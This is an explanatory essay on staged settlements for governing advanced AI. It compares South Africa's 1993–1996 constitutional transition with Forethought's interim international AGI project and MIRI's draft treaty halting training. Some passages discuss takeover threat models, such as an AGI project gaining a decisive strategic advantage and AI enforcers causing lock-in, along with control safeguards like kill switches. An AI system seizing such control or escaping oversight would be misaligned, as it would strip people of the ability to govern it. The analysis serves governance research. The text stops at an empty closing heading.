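# Staged settlement proposals for governing a transition to advanced AI

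## What a staged settlement is, and the South African model

In a staged settlement, the parties govern first under provisional rules and decide the lasting ones later, by a procedure they agreed on at the start. This is one way to address the problem that governments may have to choose lasting rules for advanced AI before anyone knows enough to choose them well. Those rules would decide who controls the most capable systems and how countries share the wealth they produce, and a mistake could be very hard to undo.

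Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Lock-in is a state of affairs that will very probably persist for an extremely long time, such as rule by a government that nobody can remove any more.

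Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) bases its proposal on compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI. Under this proposal, from the research institute MIRI, governments would monitor training runs from 10²² FLOP and forbid any above 10²⁴.

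The case for provisional rules is clearest if an intelligence explosion is a real possibility. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that after a large enough one, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. It concludes that a coalition of democratic governments should build AGI under explicitly interim arrangements. If Forethought is right, a research project's charter may become a constitution for the world, so the people who draft it should probably not make it permanent.

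A staged settlement has five parts:

1. First-stage rules, the interim arrangement, which the parties intend to replace.
2. A date or a triggering event for the second stage.
3. Limits, fixed in advance, on what the second stage may decide.
4. An arbiter, meaning a body independent of the parties that decides whether they met the agreed terms.
5. A default rule, which applies if the parties fail to agree on the second stage in time.

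A bare promise to revisit the rules later has only one of the five parts, the interim arrangement. Those who benefit from that arrangement can refuse to revisit the rules, and the others have no set date, judge or fallback to rely on. South Africa's move from apartheid to democracy had all five parts, and its constitutional documents show how each worked under pressure.

### South Africa, 1993 to 1996

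Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority kept political power for itself. In February 1990 the government announced that it would negotiate with the liberation movements, and the talks later nearly failed over who would write the new constitution. The Constitutional Court described the dispute in its first certification judgment of 1996. The government and other minority groups were ready to give up power, but they feared what an elected majority might write and wanted to help shape the framework first. The liberation movements replied that only elected representatives could write a constitution, and no party to the talks had won a free election.

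In November 1993, South Africa's negotiators agreed on a two-stage process. They would first write an interim constitution themselves. A parliament elected by all adults would then write the final one, as the liberation movements wanted. To give the minority the framework it wanted, the parliament would have to follow principles the negotiators had fixed beforehand, and an independent court would check the final text against them before it could take effect.

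The interim arrangement was the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act 200 of 1993* (1993), which took effect on 27 April 1994. It was a complete working constitution with its own bill of rights, and a coalition governed under it. A schedule set out the limits on the second stage as 34 Constitutional Principles, described in the preamble as "a solemn pact".

Most of the Principles are broad, such as those requiring one sovereign state, universal suffrage and fundamental rights that courts can enforce. A few are much more specific. Principle XVIII, in the version the Court applied, ruled out provincial powers "substantially less than" those in the interim constitution. Principle XXXII kept the coalition form of government in place until 30 April 1999, so part of the bargain was to outlast the interim constitution.

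Section 74 barred any amendment of the Principles, or of the requirement that the Court certify that the final text complied with them. The new parliament could change the rest of the chapter on constitution-making by a two-thirds vote.

That parliament's two houses sat together as the Constitutional Assembly, which had 490 members. The Assembly had two years from the lower house's first sitting to pass a text, which required two-thirds of all members, or 327 votes. Any fifth of the members could ask the Court for an opinion on a draft, so small parties could learn early if the majority was departing from the Principles.

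Under the default rule, a draft with majority support but less than two-thirds went to a panel of seven constitutional experts from outside party politics, who had 30 days to recommend amendments unanimously. If the draft still fell short of two-thirds, a simple majority could choose a draft to put to a national referendum once the Court had certified it. The draft then needed 60 percent of the votes cast. If voters rejected it, or if the two years ran out with no text, the President had to dissolve Parliament. The next Assembly would have one year to pass a text and would need only 60 percent of its members, or 294 votes if its size did not change.

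The deadlock steps put pressure on both sides. A minority that blocked a text could expect a lower threshold the next time, and a majority that refused to compromise risked its seats in an early election. The Principles and the Court's check applied at every step, so the majority remained bound by the pact even when the threshold fell. The chapter set no expiry date for the interim constitution, and the same deadlock steps applied to the next Assembly. In the worst case, South Africa would have had further rounds of provisional government with elections in between. Neither side could win outright by stalling, but nothing guaranteed that the second stage would arrive.

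A few weeks before the deadline, the Assembly changed the default rule. The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act* (1996) rewrote the deadlock steps. The Gazette version shows in brackets the words that the Assembly struck out, including those that dissolved Parliament automatically at the end of the two years. According to an Assembly paper in the We the People SA archive, the members wanted the change so that they could send the draft to the expert panel if the vote on 8 May fell short of two-thirds.

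The Act also added a procedure for a refusal by the Court, which the 1993 chapter had lacked. Under the new section 73A, the Assembly would have three months to repair a rejected text, and one month after any further refusal.

This was probably just a sensible administrative change. Still, the parties could amend their own deadline, though not the Principles, and they softened it shortly before it fell due.

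The deadline still mattered. According to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to the Constitutional Assembly*, the parties still disagreed about property, education and labour a week before it, and they settled education only on the night of 7 May. On 8 May 1996, about 86 percent of the Assembly's members voted for the text.

### The Court's refusal

The negotiators had created the arbiter, the Constitutional Court, in the interim constitution. It had 11 members, and a separate commission screened judicial appointments. The court's hearing on the text ran from 1 to 11 July. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *The Constitutional Court's first ruling* reports that at least 47 advocates represented 29 parties, organisations and individuals, and describes the hearing as probably the largest in the country's legal history.

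The judges asked only whether every provision complied with the Principles, and said they had no right to comment on whether the Assembly's political choices were wise. On 6 September they refused to certify the text. Among other faults, it allowed constitutional amendments without any special procedure, gave the bill of rights no extra protection, and shielded two ordinary statutes from constitutional review. It also failed to secure the independence of watchdogs such as the Auditor-General.

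The judges had the most trouble with provincial powers. They compared the two constitutions power by power, including policing and taxation, and concluded that the provinces' loss was substantial. In the September judgment they conceded that such a weighing is partly subjective and that the Assembly might be better placed to do it. The negotiators had given the court a good deal of discretion by writing "substantially" into the pact.

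The refusal could have broken the settlement, but it did not. Leaders across the political spectrum welcomed the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution*, and President Nelson Mandela told reporters that the judges had found the basic structure acceptable. It helped that the judges had described the faults as ones the Assembly could easily repair.

The parties had agreed on all eight rejected clauses by 7 October, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Back to the Constitutional Assembly*. Four days later the Constitutional Assembly passed an amended text by 370 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions, as recorded in *Certification of the Amended Text of the National Constitution*, its written argument to the Court.

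The second hearing drew far less opposition. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) records that the National Party, the largest opposition party, had dropped the objections it raised in July. The Inkatha Freedom Party objected both times, and the Court heard its objections even though it was the only party in Parliament that had left the drafting process.

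The Court certified the text on 4 December 1996. The provinces still had less power than under the interim constitution, but the judges no longer found the difference substantial, according to South African History Online's summary.

Certification was final, so no court could reopen the question even if the judges later decided they had made a mistake. But the Principles may have bound the country only briefly. The Constitutional Assembly argued that they governed the final constitution only at the moment it took effect, and that later parliaments could depart from them by following the special amendment procedure. On that reading, the minority groups accepted a guaranteed starting point and a slow way of changing it, rather than a permanent guarantee.

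### Why parties accept the bargain

One reason to stage a settlement is speed, since the old order could end before the negotiators had finished the final constitution. They agreed on the interim constitution in November 1993, and it was in force by the following April. The Constitutional Court did not approve the final text until December 1996. If the country had waited for that text, either the minority government would have stayed in office for more than two more years or the talks would have collapsed.

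Staging also reduces the fear of permanent loss, which was the main obstacle in South Africa and which the Principles and the Court were created to address. A party will more readily sign a rule it dislikes if the rule is provisional and the party believes the second stage will come. That belief has to be well founded, however. If one side privately expects the interim arrangement to last, it will bargain over the interim terms as hard as over permanent ones, and staging will save no time.

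The remaining reason for staging a settlement is that better information will be available later. South Africa offers only modest support for this reason. The 1994 election showed how much support each party had, and the Assembly collected submissions from the public, but the parties broadly knew what a constitution does and what they wanted from one. They were mostly uncertain about each other. With advanced AI, there is also uncertainty about the technology the rules would govern, including whether its makers can control it. Waiting is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for South Africa, as long as the interim arrangement keeps the choice open.

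### Where advanced AI differs

The South African timetable relied on conditions staying roughly the same. More than two and a half years passed between the start of the interim constitution and the Court's certificate, and the balance between the parties changed little in that time. An intelligence explosion could upset the balance between the parties to an AI settlement within the first stage. A government that signed because it feared its rivals might be so far ahead by the agreed date that it no longer had reason to fear them. The interim rules could also become outdated. Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make their own agreement less effective.

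Enforcement by AI might also never weaken. Provisional rules have always depended on people to carry them out, and people retire, lose conviction or refuse orders, so a regime that lasts longer than people want tends to weaken. AI systems enforcing an interim arrangement need not do any of these things, so some writers fear that the first stage would end in lock-in.

South Africa's parties lived under one legal order, and the new constitution could not take effect until the Constitutional Court certified it. Rival states building advanced AI have no court whose refusal would bind them all. Governments have completed a staged agreement without such a court, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did between 1964 and 1973. But a great power could ignore an arbiter's ruling on AI that it disliked, and the other parties would then have to decide what they were willing to do about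 it.

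## The case for an interim international project to build AGI

One kind of staged settlement would allow AGI development only inside a single project that several governments own and run under temporary rules. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and his colleague Rose Hadshar gave the reasons for such a project in *AGI and World Government* (January 2026). MacAskill drafted a treaty for it in another Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026).

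Both notes are closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications, and the authors do not currently plan to pursue this line of research. MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong, but he wanted a concrete plan to exist in case an event suddenly makes governments willing to set up such a project.

### How a research project could become a government

The argument assumes that developers can align AGI, or make it behave as they intend. They must then choose a model specification, the document that states how an AI system should behave and whom it should obey. Someone also has to settle the cases the specification leaves unclear and decide when to change it. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project's governing board is the obvious candidate, which would by default control the AGI and any later systems the project builds.

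If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, those later systems soon include superintelligence. Unless others act quickly, the project then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It might automate over 99 percent of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The authors call these examples speculative. But if something like this happened, the board would decide what came next for the whole world. It could give power back, for example by publishing the models, but nobody could force it to.

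How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely. They argue that nobody can rule out a very fast and long one concentrated in a single project, though they do not claim to know how large it would be.

How likely the project is to become a world government also depends on who runs it. A company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more hard power and can take it over. No government has that power over a national project, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain, since it would have more hard power, might contain the whole chip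 supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

The coalition that MacAskill and Hadshar recommend is also the project that outsiders would find hardest to stop from becoming a world government, which is awkward for their proposal. They claim only that if an AGI project may end up governing the world, a coalition of democracies is a better candidate than a company or a single state. They say they are not arguing for the coalition all things considered.

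There are two reasons not to leave AGI to companies, even if they are the easiest to restrain. First, nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. A company's chief executive or largest shareholders might control its AGI, and the chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. Second, MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to step in anyway, hastily and without involving other countries.

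Events in 2026 have fit that prediction so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that President Trump was open in June to partial government ownership of AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that by July his administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both events point towards control by one government, though neither is a takeover.

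### Why several democracies, and why only for a time

The main reason for involving several governments is to reduce the risk of autocracy. In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong version of their note, MacAskill and Hadshar offer a deliberately simple model. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian impulses at any one time. If one leader controls the project, the risk that this leader tries to make it autocratic is 20 percent. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16 percent for four leaders.

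The real risk is probably much higher, because the model treats the leaders as independent. If there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis that turns all of them authoritarian together, adding members cannot bring the risk below 5 percent. The model also covers only one moment, but several leaders would hold office during a long interim arrangement. On the same 20 percent assumption, the chance that at least one of four successive US presidents had authoritarian impulses would be 59 percent. This supports both sharing control and keeping the interim period short.

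MacAskill and Hadshar would limit the coalition to democracies. They doubt the US would accept a global democracy and fear that pushing for one could lead it to build AGI alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent.

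Their most debatable argument is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. This makes sense if the aim is to represent diverse moral views, since a large population probably contains most of them already. It is much less persuasive as an answer to the billions of people who would have no vote.

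The case for making the arrangement temporary is that designing a good world government for a world with AGI is very hard, and people would probably do it much better after more thought and with the help of AGI and superintelligence. MacAskill had already argued in *How to make the future better* that any major new institution of this kind should have explicitly temporary governance.

However, the AI systems giving that help would belong to the project, and the interim board would have chosen their specification. Whoever controlled the first stage could therefore influence the advice that shaped the second stage. MacAskill's draft partly addresses this by calling for constraints that prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

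Temporary terms also save time, as MacAskill and Hadshar argued in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They studied Intelsat, a satellite organisation in which the US accepted less influence later in return for speed and early control. They concede that the US may be less willing to make that trade for AGI if its dominance grows, as it might in an intelligence explosion.

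### The draft treaty

MacAskill's treaty would create an organisation called Intelsat for AGI with nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip supply chain depends on them.

Taiwan is essential to that supply chain too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. He presumes that the US would not accept China as a founder, but both China and Taiwan could join later as ordinary members. He admits that the group is unjust to most of the world's population, and defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI.

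The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because he wants the project to have a big enough lead to slow down or stop at crucial points. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

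To protect the lead, members would give up most frontier training of their own. They could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the organisation's approval, and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation could change this threshold as algorithms improved. The 10²⁷ threshold is a thousand times higher than the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, because they want nobody to build superintelligence yet, while MacAskill wants one supervised project to build it.

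Countries that stay outside could still be "in good standing" if they verifiably kept to the compute threshold and did not attack members. They would receive:

- a share of the profits, through a reserved 10 percent of the equity
- paid access to some of the project's models, and trade in products developed with AI
- a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty
- a fair share of newly valuable resources

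Countries in good standing would receive benefits, and members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade. The benefits matter for safety as well as fairness, since a country that expects a foreign project to end up ruling it has a motive to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. But the members would vote on who was in good standing, and a country they accused of breaking the rules would have no independent body to appeal to.

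### The missing second stage

The treaty is explicitly interim. Its members would have to replace its rules with definitive, second-stage arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI were developed in 2031, for example, they would have until 2036.

The deadline depends heavily on the definition of AGI. MacAskill's AGI must do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. This isn't limited to cognitive work, so AI might automate AI research, and set off an intelligence explosion, years before it could do every plumber's job at a lower price. The five years would start only at that later point, with the interim board in charge throughout. The fixed date of 2045 at least prevents an endless argument about whether AGI has arrived.

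The draft has two of the five parts of a staged settlement, the interim arrangement and the date. It does not limit what can be decided in the second stage. The promises to outside countries could serve as limits, much as the Constitutional Principles did in South Africa, but no clause makes them binding on the definitive arrangements.

The draft also provides no arbiter. An expert committee may, if necessary, decide when the project has reached AGI, but MacAskill does not say who appoints it and gives it no power to judge whether the members have kept their promises. The draft sets no default rule in case the deadline passes without agreement, and it does not settle who would negotiate the definitive arrangements or what majority could adopt them.

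This is only a plain-English sketch in the appendix to a research note, and a later drafter could add all of these. A default rule might cut the US share of the votes below half on the day the deadline passed. Without such a rule, a deadlock would probably leave the interim rules in force, so any member that preferred them would have a reason to stall.

### Working out the votes

The US is the member most likely to prefer the interim rules, since it would hold 52 percent of the equity, and votes are allocated by equity. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would hold the reserved 10 percent, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages to other countries and to companies.

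Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These decisions include the constraints on the model specification, model deployment, the good standing of non-members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

The US would seem at first to need help with these. If every share carried a vote, the US and all eight other founders would together have 67 percent, barely above two-thirds. The other founders hold a little under 2 percent each on average, so if one refused, the rest would usually need votes from outside the founding group.

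Shares that companies buy carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting equity counted, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone. It could also do so on the first day if unsold shares did not count.

The sum is less certain because 10 percent of shares are reserved for non-members in good standing. MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so those shares may carry no vote.

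| Who buys the 23 percent | Does the reserved 10 percent vote? | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| Countries only | No | 57.8% | No |
| Half countries, half companies | Yes | 58.8% | No |
| Companies only | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies only | No | 77.6% | Yes |

If the reserved shares carry votes, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for the US to reach two-thirds, but if those shares carry no votes, 12 points would be enough. Whether America's allies have any real power over the most important decisions could therefore depend on who buys shares, and the US government could encourage American companies to buy them.

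Under the draft treaty text, the US might be able to amend the treaty alone, and so postpone or delete the deadline for definitive arrangements. MacAskill probably did not intend this. The body of the note says a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft text omits that condition. If it were included, the US would need five other founders, so the support of the other four Five Eyes countries would not be enough. South Africa's parties could change their deadline too, but only with broad support.

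The omission also undermines the model of autocracy risk. The *n* in 0.2ⁿ is the number of leaders who would have to cooperate, and a large membership does not raise it if one member can outvote the rest. If the US can make major decisions alone, *n* is 1 and the risk returns to 20 percent. With the founders' rule, *n* is 6 and the risk falls below one in 10,000, provided that leaders respect the vote. In case a leader does not, MacAskill proposes physical safeguards, including kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among the founders.

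Restoring the founders' rule would fix only half of the problem, because the US could still veto any amendment. All the other members together could never hold more than 48 percent of the votes. If the treaty has no arbiter or default rule when the founders sign it, they can add one later only with American consent, and by then the US may need them much less. So they would have to get the second-stage terms into the original treaty.

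### Why countries might join

An international project would appeal to the US, which would largely control a monopoly on AGI while other countries shared the cost. The US would have first access to advanced chips, and could get its partners to stop selling them to countries outside the agreement. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if their countries had a stake, and some of the best American researchers might prefer an international project to a purely national one.

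MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make. The Netherlands makes lithography machines that chipmakers cannot currently replace, and it could withhold them or supply them to China instead. Governments could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival, as European countries did with Airbus. Some might threaten cyberattacks or war. He suggests that a small group of democracies should form a coalition before bargaining with the US.

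MacAskill accepts that many of these threats are far from anything governments would do today. They become more plausible if leaders believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it could disempower everyone else. But he thinks it more likely that the American political elite will see AI as roughly as important as electricity or the internet. In that case, he says, a project is less likely, though cost-sharing would still be a reason to have one.

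The other countries have a simpler reason to join. If the US builds AGI alone, they may get little of the benefit and no control, and at worst lose all power over their own future. Membership would give them profits, frontier chips and some influence. Even a poor offer is therefore worth accepting, which is why MacAskill can give the US such generous terms. For the same reason, these countries may sign without insisting on a proper second stage.

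### The authors' doubts

MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to a purely American one, regulated private companies, or a project led by the United Nations. He thinks it would be more feasible than a UN-led project and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. But it would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

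He also worries that bureaucracy could make the project so slow that it falls behind its competitors, or so incompetent that it loses control of its AI. Involving more governments could also make secrets harder to protect. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the notes, proposes limiting foreign influence to address these problems. The US would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have a say in only a few important decisions. That should help with speed, but it makes the rules for those few decisions much more important.

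The more serious doubt is about concentrated power. Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, had concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralising Western AGI development was probably harmful on balance, though they were very uncertain. They argued that a single project would have no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses, and asked what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. The Intelsat study similarly leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

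MacAskill has become more hesitant about such a project. In a footnote to the newsletter version of his note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he now gives more weight to the possibility that a software-only intelligence explosion will be relatively muted, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment. If both are true, regulated companies could probably manage the transition, and the project would concentrate a great deal of power for little gain.

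## The case for pausing development while the rules are written

MacAskill's international project would bring AGI sooner to give its members a lead they could use to slow down later. Other plans begin with a pause, in which developers stop at an agreed point while governments write rules. Work then resumes under those rules, if it resumes at all.

MacAskill proposed a plan of this kind too, a convention lasting one month. MIRI drafted a much longer halt, which might last for decades.

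### A one-month convention

In a note Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill considers what would happen if AI sped up technological development as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then face a series of new problems within months or a few years, with hardly any rules in place for many of them. He suggests that the US promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once an intelligence explosion begins, and hold a convention during that month to draft treaties.

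Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing model weights. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. The delegates would give input, but the US would probably make the final decisions. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when countries earned membership partly by joining the war against the Axis and the US wrote almost all of the charter.

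The agenda would be long. Delegates would discuss limits on further AI development, spending on AI safety, and whether superintelligence should be in many hands or only a few. They would also draft rules for:

- new weapons of mass destruction, and very advanced persuasion or surveillance
- newly valuable resources, such as solar power in space and deuterium in the oceans, which is a fuel for fusion
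- protecting democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police
- the rights of digital beings, meaning AI systems that may be sentient

MacAskill would have governments hold one general convention rather than a separate one on each subject, because he expects the issues to reach politicians at about the same time and to affect each other. Such a convention could also take up problems that nobody has thought of yet.

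### Choosing the moment

An intelligence explosion has no obvious starting point, so a panel of leading experts would declare that it had begun, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic indicators as guidelines. MacAskill thinks politicians and the public would find it easier to respond to a declared start than to a gradual acceleration. Think-tanks could also prepare well ahead, much as people often draft most of a new constitution before the convention meets.

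If the panel waits too long, AI may already be dangerous, and one country may be so far ahead that the others have nothing to bargain with. MacAskill wants the delegates to meet while other countries' threats, even of nuclear retaliation, still carry weight. If the panel acts too early, politicians will think the explosion is remote, and the delegates will not yet have AI good enough to help them think.

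There may be no moment that meets all of these conditions. An AI system that can give expert help with a treaty on space resources can probably also help a good deal with AI research, so AI might become dangerous at the same time as it becomes useful as an adviser.

The panel could also be wrong. A reader of Forethought's note commented that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never came and neglect dangers that were building gradually. The reader added that countries that did not believe in an intelligence explosion might promise large concessions because they never expected to make them. That would make the plan easier to agree on but harder to carry out.

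### Would the US stop, and would the treaties hold?

MacAskill argues that the US might agree to pause even if it is ahead and has an obvious reason to carry on and take all the power for itself. He says a promise to pause would make other countries less likely to steal model weights, cut off supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion that might undermine their own position. And he thinks they act partly on ideology, so they might give up a small part of an enormous gain in wealth.

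A short pause would give up fairly little of the American lead over China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts that lead at around seven months, so a month's pause would shorten it by about a seventh even if China kept going. However, a month may not be long enough to draft the treaties.

MacAskill suggests that machine learning researchers could put pressure on the US by agreeing to stop work after the threshold unless the government kept its promise. His note includes no formal sanction against a government that changed its mind. It also does not specify who would appoint the panel, which matters because a government that regretted its promise would want experts who were slow to declare an explosion.

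The treaties may be hard to enforce, since the US might soon be powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the US may choose to follow them anyway, but this is only a hope. He also suggests that the delegates could build in enforcement, for example by agreeing that all further AI development must go through an international collaboration. The convention would then have to set up something like the project he drafted separately, and would face the same problem of deciding how many votes the US should have.

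### MIRI's open-ended halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team released its draft agreement in November 2025, and a version appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. The team argues that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is reason enough to stop. It accepts that governments do not yet have the political will to do so. In an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and offer the text as an illustration.

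The US and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The Council would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, who could change a compute threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much compute to train. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Governments cannot stop people from using the many models whose weights are already public, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them.

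A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to report its code, its data and how much computation it would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause the run if the model's capabilities or behaviour looked worrying.

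Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility to make secret training difficult. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI estimates that they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single small cluster would be of little use to someone trying to break the ban.

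MIRI would restrict research too, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken the thresholds every year. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training it outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

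Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and once the Council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But approval would require consensus, so on a council of two, the US and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would therefore have to rely heavily on its own intelligence services. If a party had credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the agreement was trying to build superintelligence, it could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes.

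The drafters focus on training because they did not think the models of August 2025 could do much to help create superintelligence. That assumption is much less safe now. They accept that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that this would be more invasive.

### How the halt could end

Under Article XV, the agreement would have no expiry date. A review conference would meet every three years to assess how the agreement was working. All parties could attend, but only the Council could amend the text. The US and China could therefore lift the halt together, and no other country could lift it or stop them.

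A country could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it left, the other countries could still take action against it if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters deliberately made the right to withdraw of little use because they fear that one departure could restart the race.

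None of the fifteen articles gives a condition for ending the halt. In the report that accompanies them, MIRI leaves the details open but suggests some conditions that governments might set:

- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

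World leaders might require progress on other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power. MIRI thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

An appendix sketches a possible path in six stages. The first four lead up to the agreement and put it into force, and in the fifth the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. The appendix gives only one sentence to the sixth, in which the world builds superintelligence safely. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the halt as time for research and coordination but gives no conditions for ending it.

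### The dispute over the exit plan

Some AI safety researchers object that MIRI has no good plan for ending its proposed halt. They would let development continue slowly, up to the most powerful models that developers can confidently control, and use those models to speed up alignment research. They think MIRI's halt would deprive alignment researchers of capable models and computing power for experiments, so the work needed to end the halt safely would take longer. A longer halt would also give governments more chances to pull out.

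Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules. It could allow more development once researchers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low. Defenders see little point in specifying the test now, because the people who decide will know more than anyone does today. Researchers could also ask for more computing power, and the draft lets the technical body authorise training above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations.

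MIRI is also sceptical that AI can do the alignment research. Early AGI systems might not be able to solve the hardest problems quickly, and developers might not be able to align or control those systems. More capable systems would be more likely to solve these problems, but building them would be more dangerous.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The agreement does have an exit procedure, which lets the Council raise the limits whenever its members agree. But it doesn't include a test for deciding when to raise them, set a deadline for writing one, or make anyone responsible for writing it. If China thought it was safe to proceed and the US did not, the halt would continue.

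This is a common gap in treaties. Finke reviewed a range of arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none named specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its goal. Finke then graded several ways of deciding when to relax a compute limit:

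| Basis for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

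These grades are one researcher's judgement, and the "medium" for an absence of incidents seems generous. As Finke notes, a good record with restricted AI is weak evidence of what would happen without the restrictions, and someone who wanted to keep them could cause incidents on purpose. Still, the table shows why an exit from the restrictions is hard to design. Progress in safety tracks the risk best, but it is harder to verify than a date, and governments could reach the date without knowing whether AI has become safe.

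As a compromise, Finke recommends that the limit last five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to accept these conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

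This would supply the deadline and the responsible body that MIRI's draft lacks. But Finke warns that when a limit has a fixed end date, developers can spend the time preparing to expand as soon as it expires, and lobbyists know when to press governments not to renew it.

### Pausing only when a model fails

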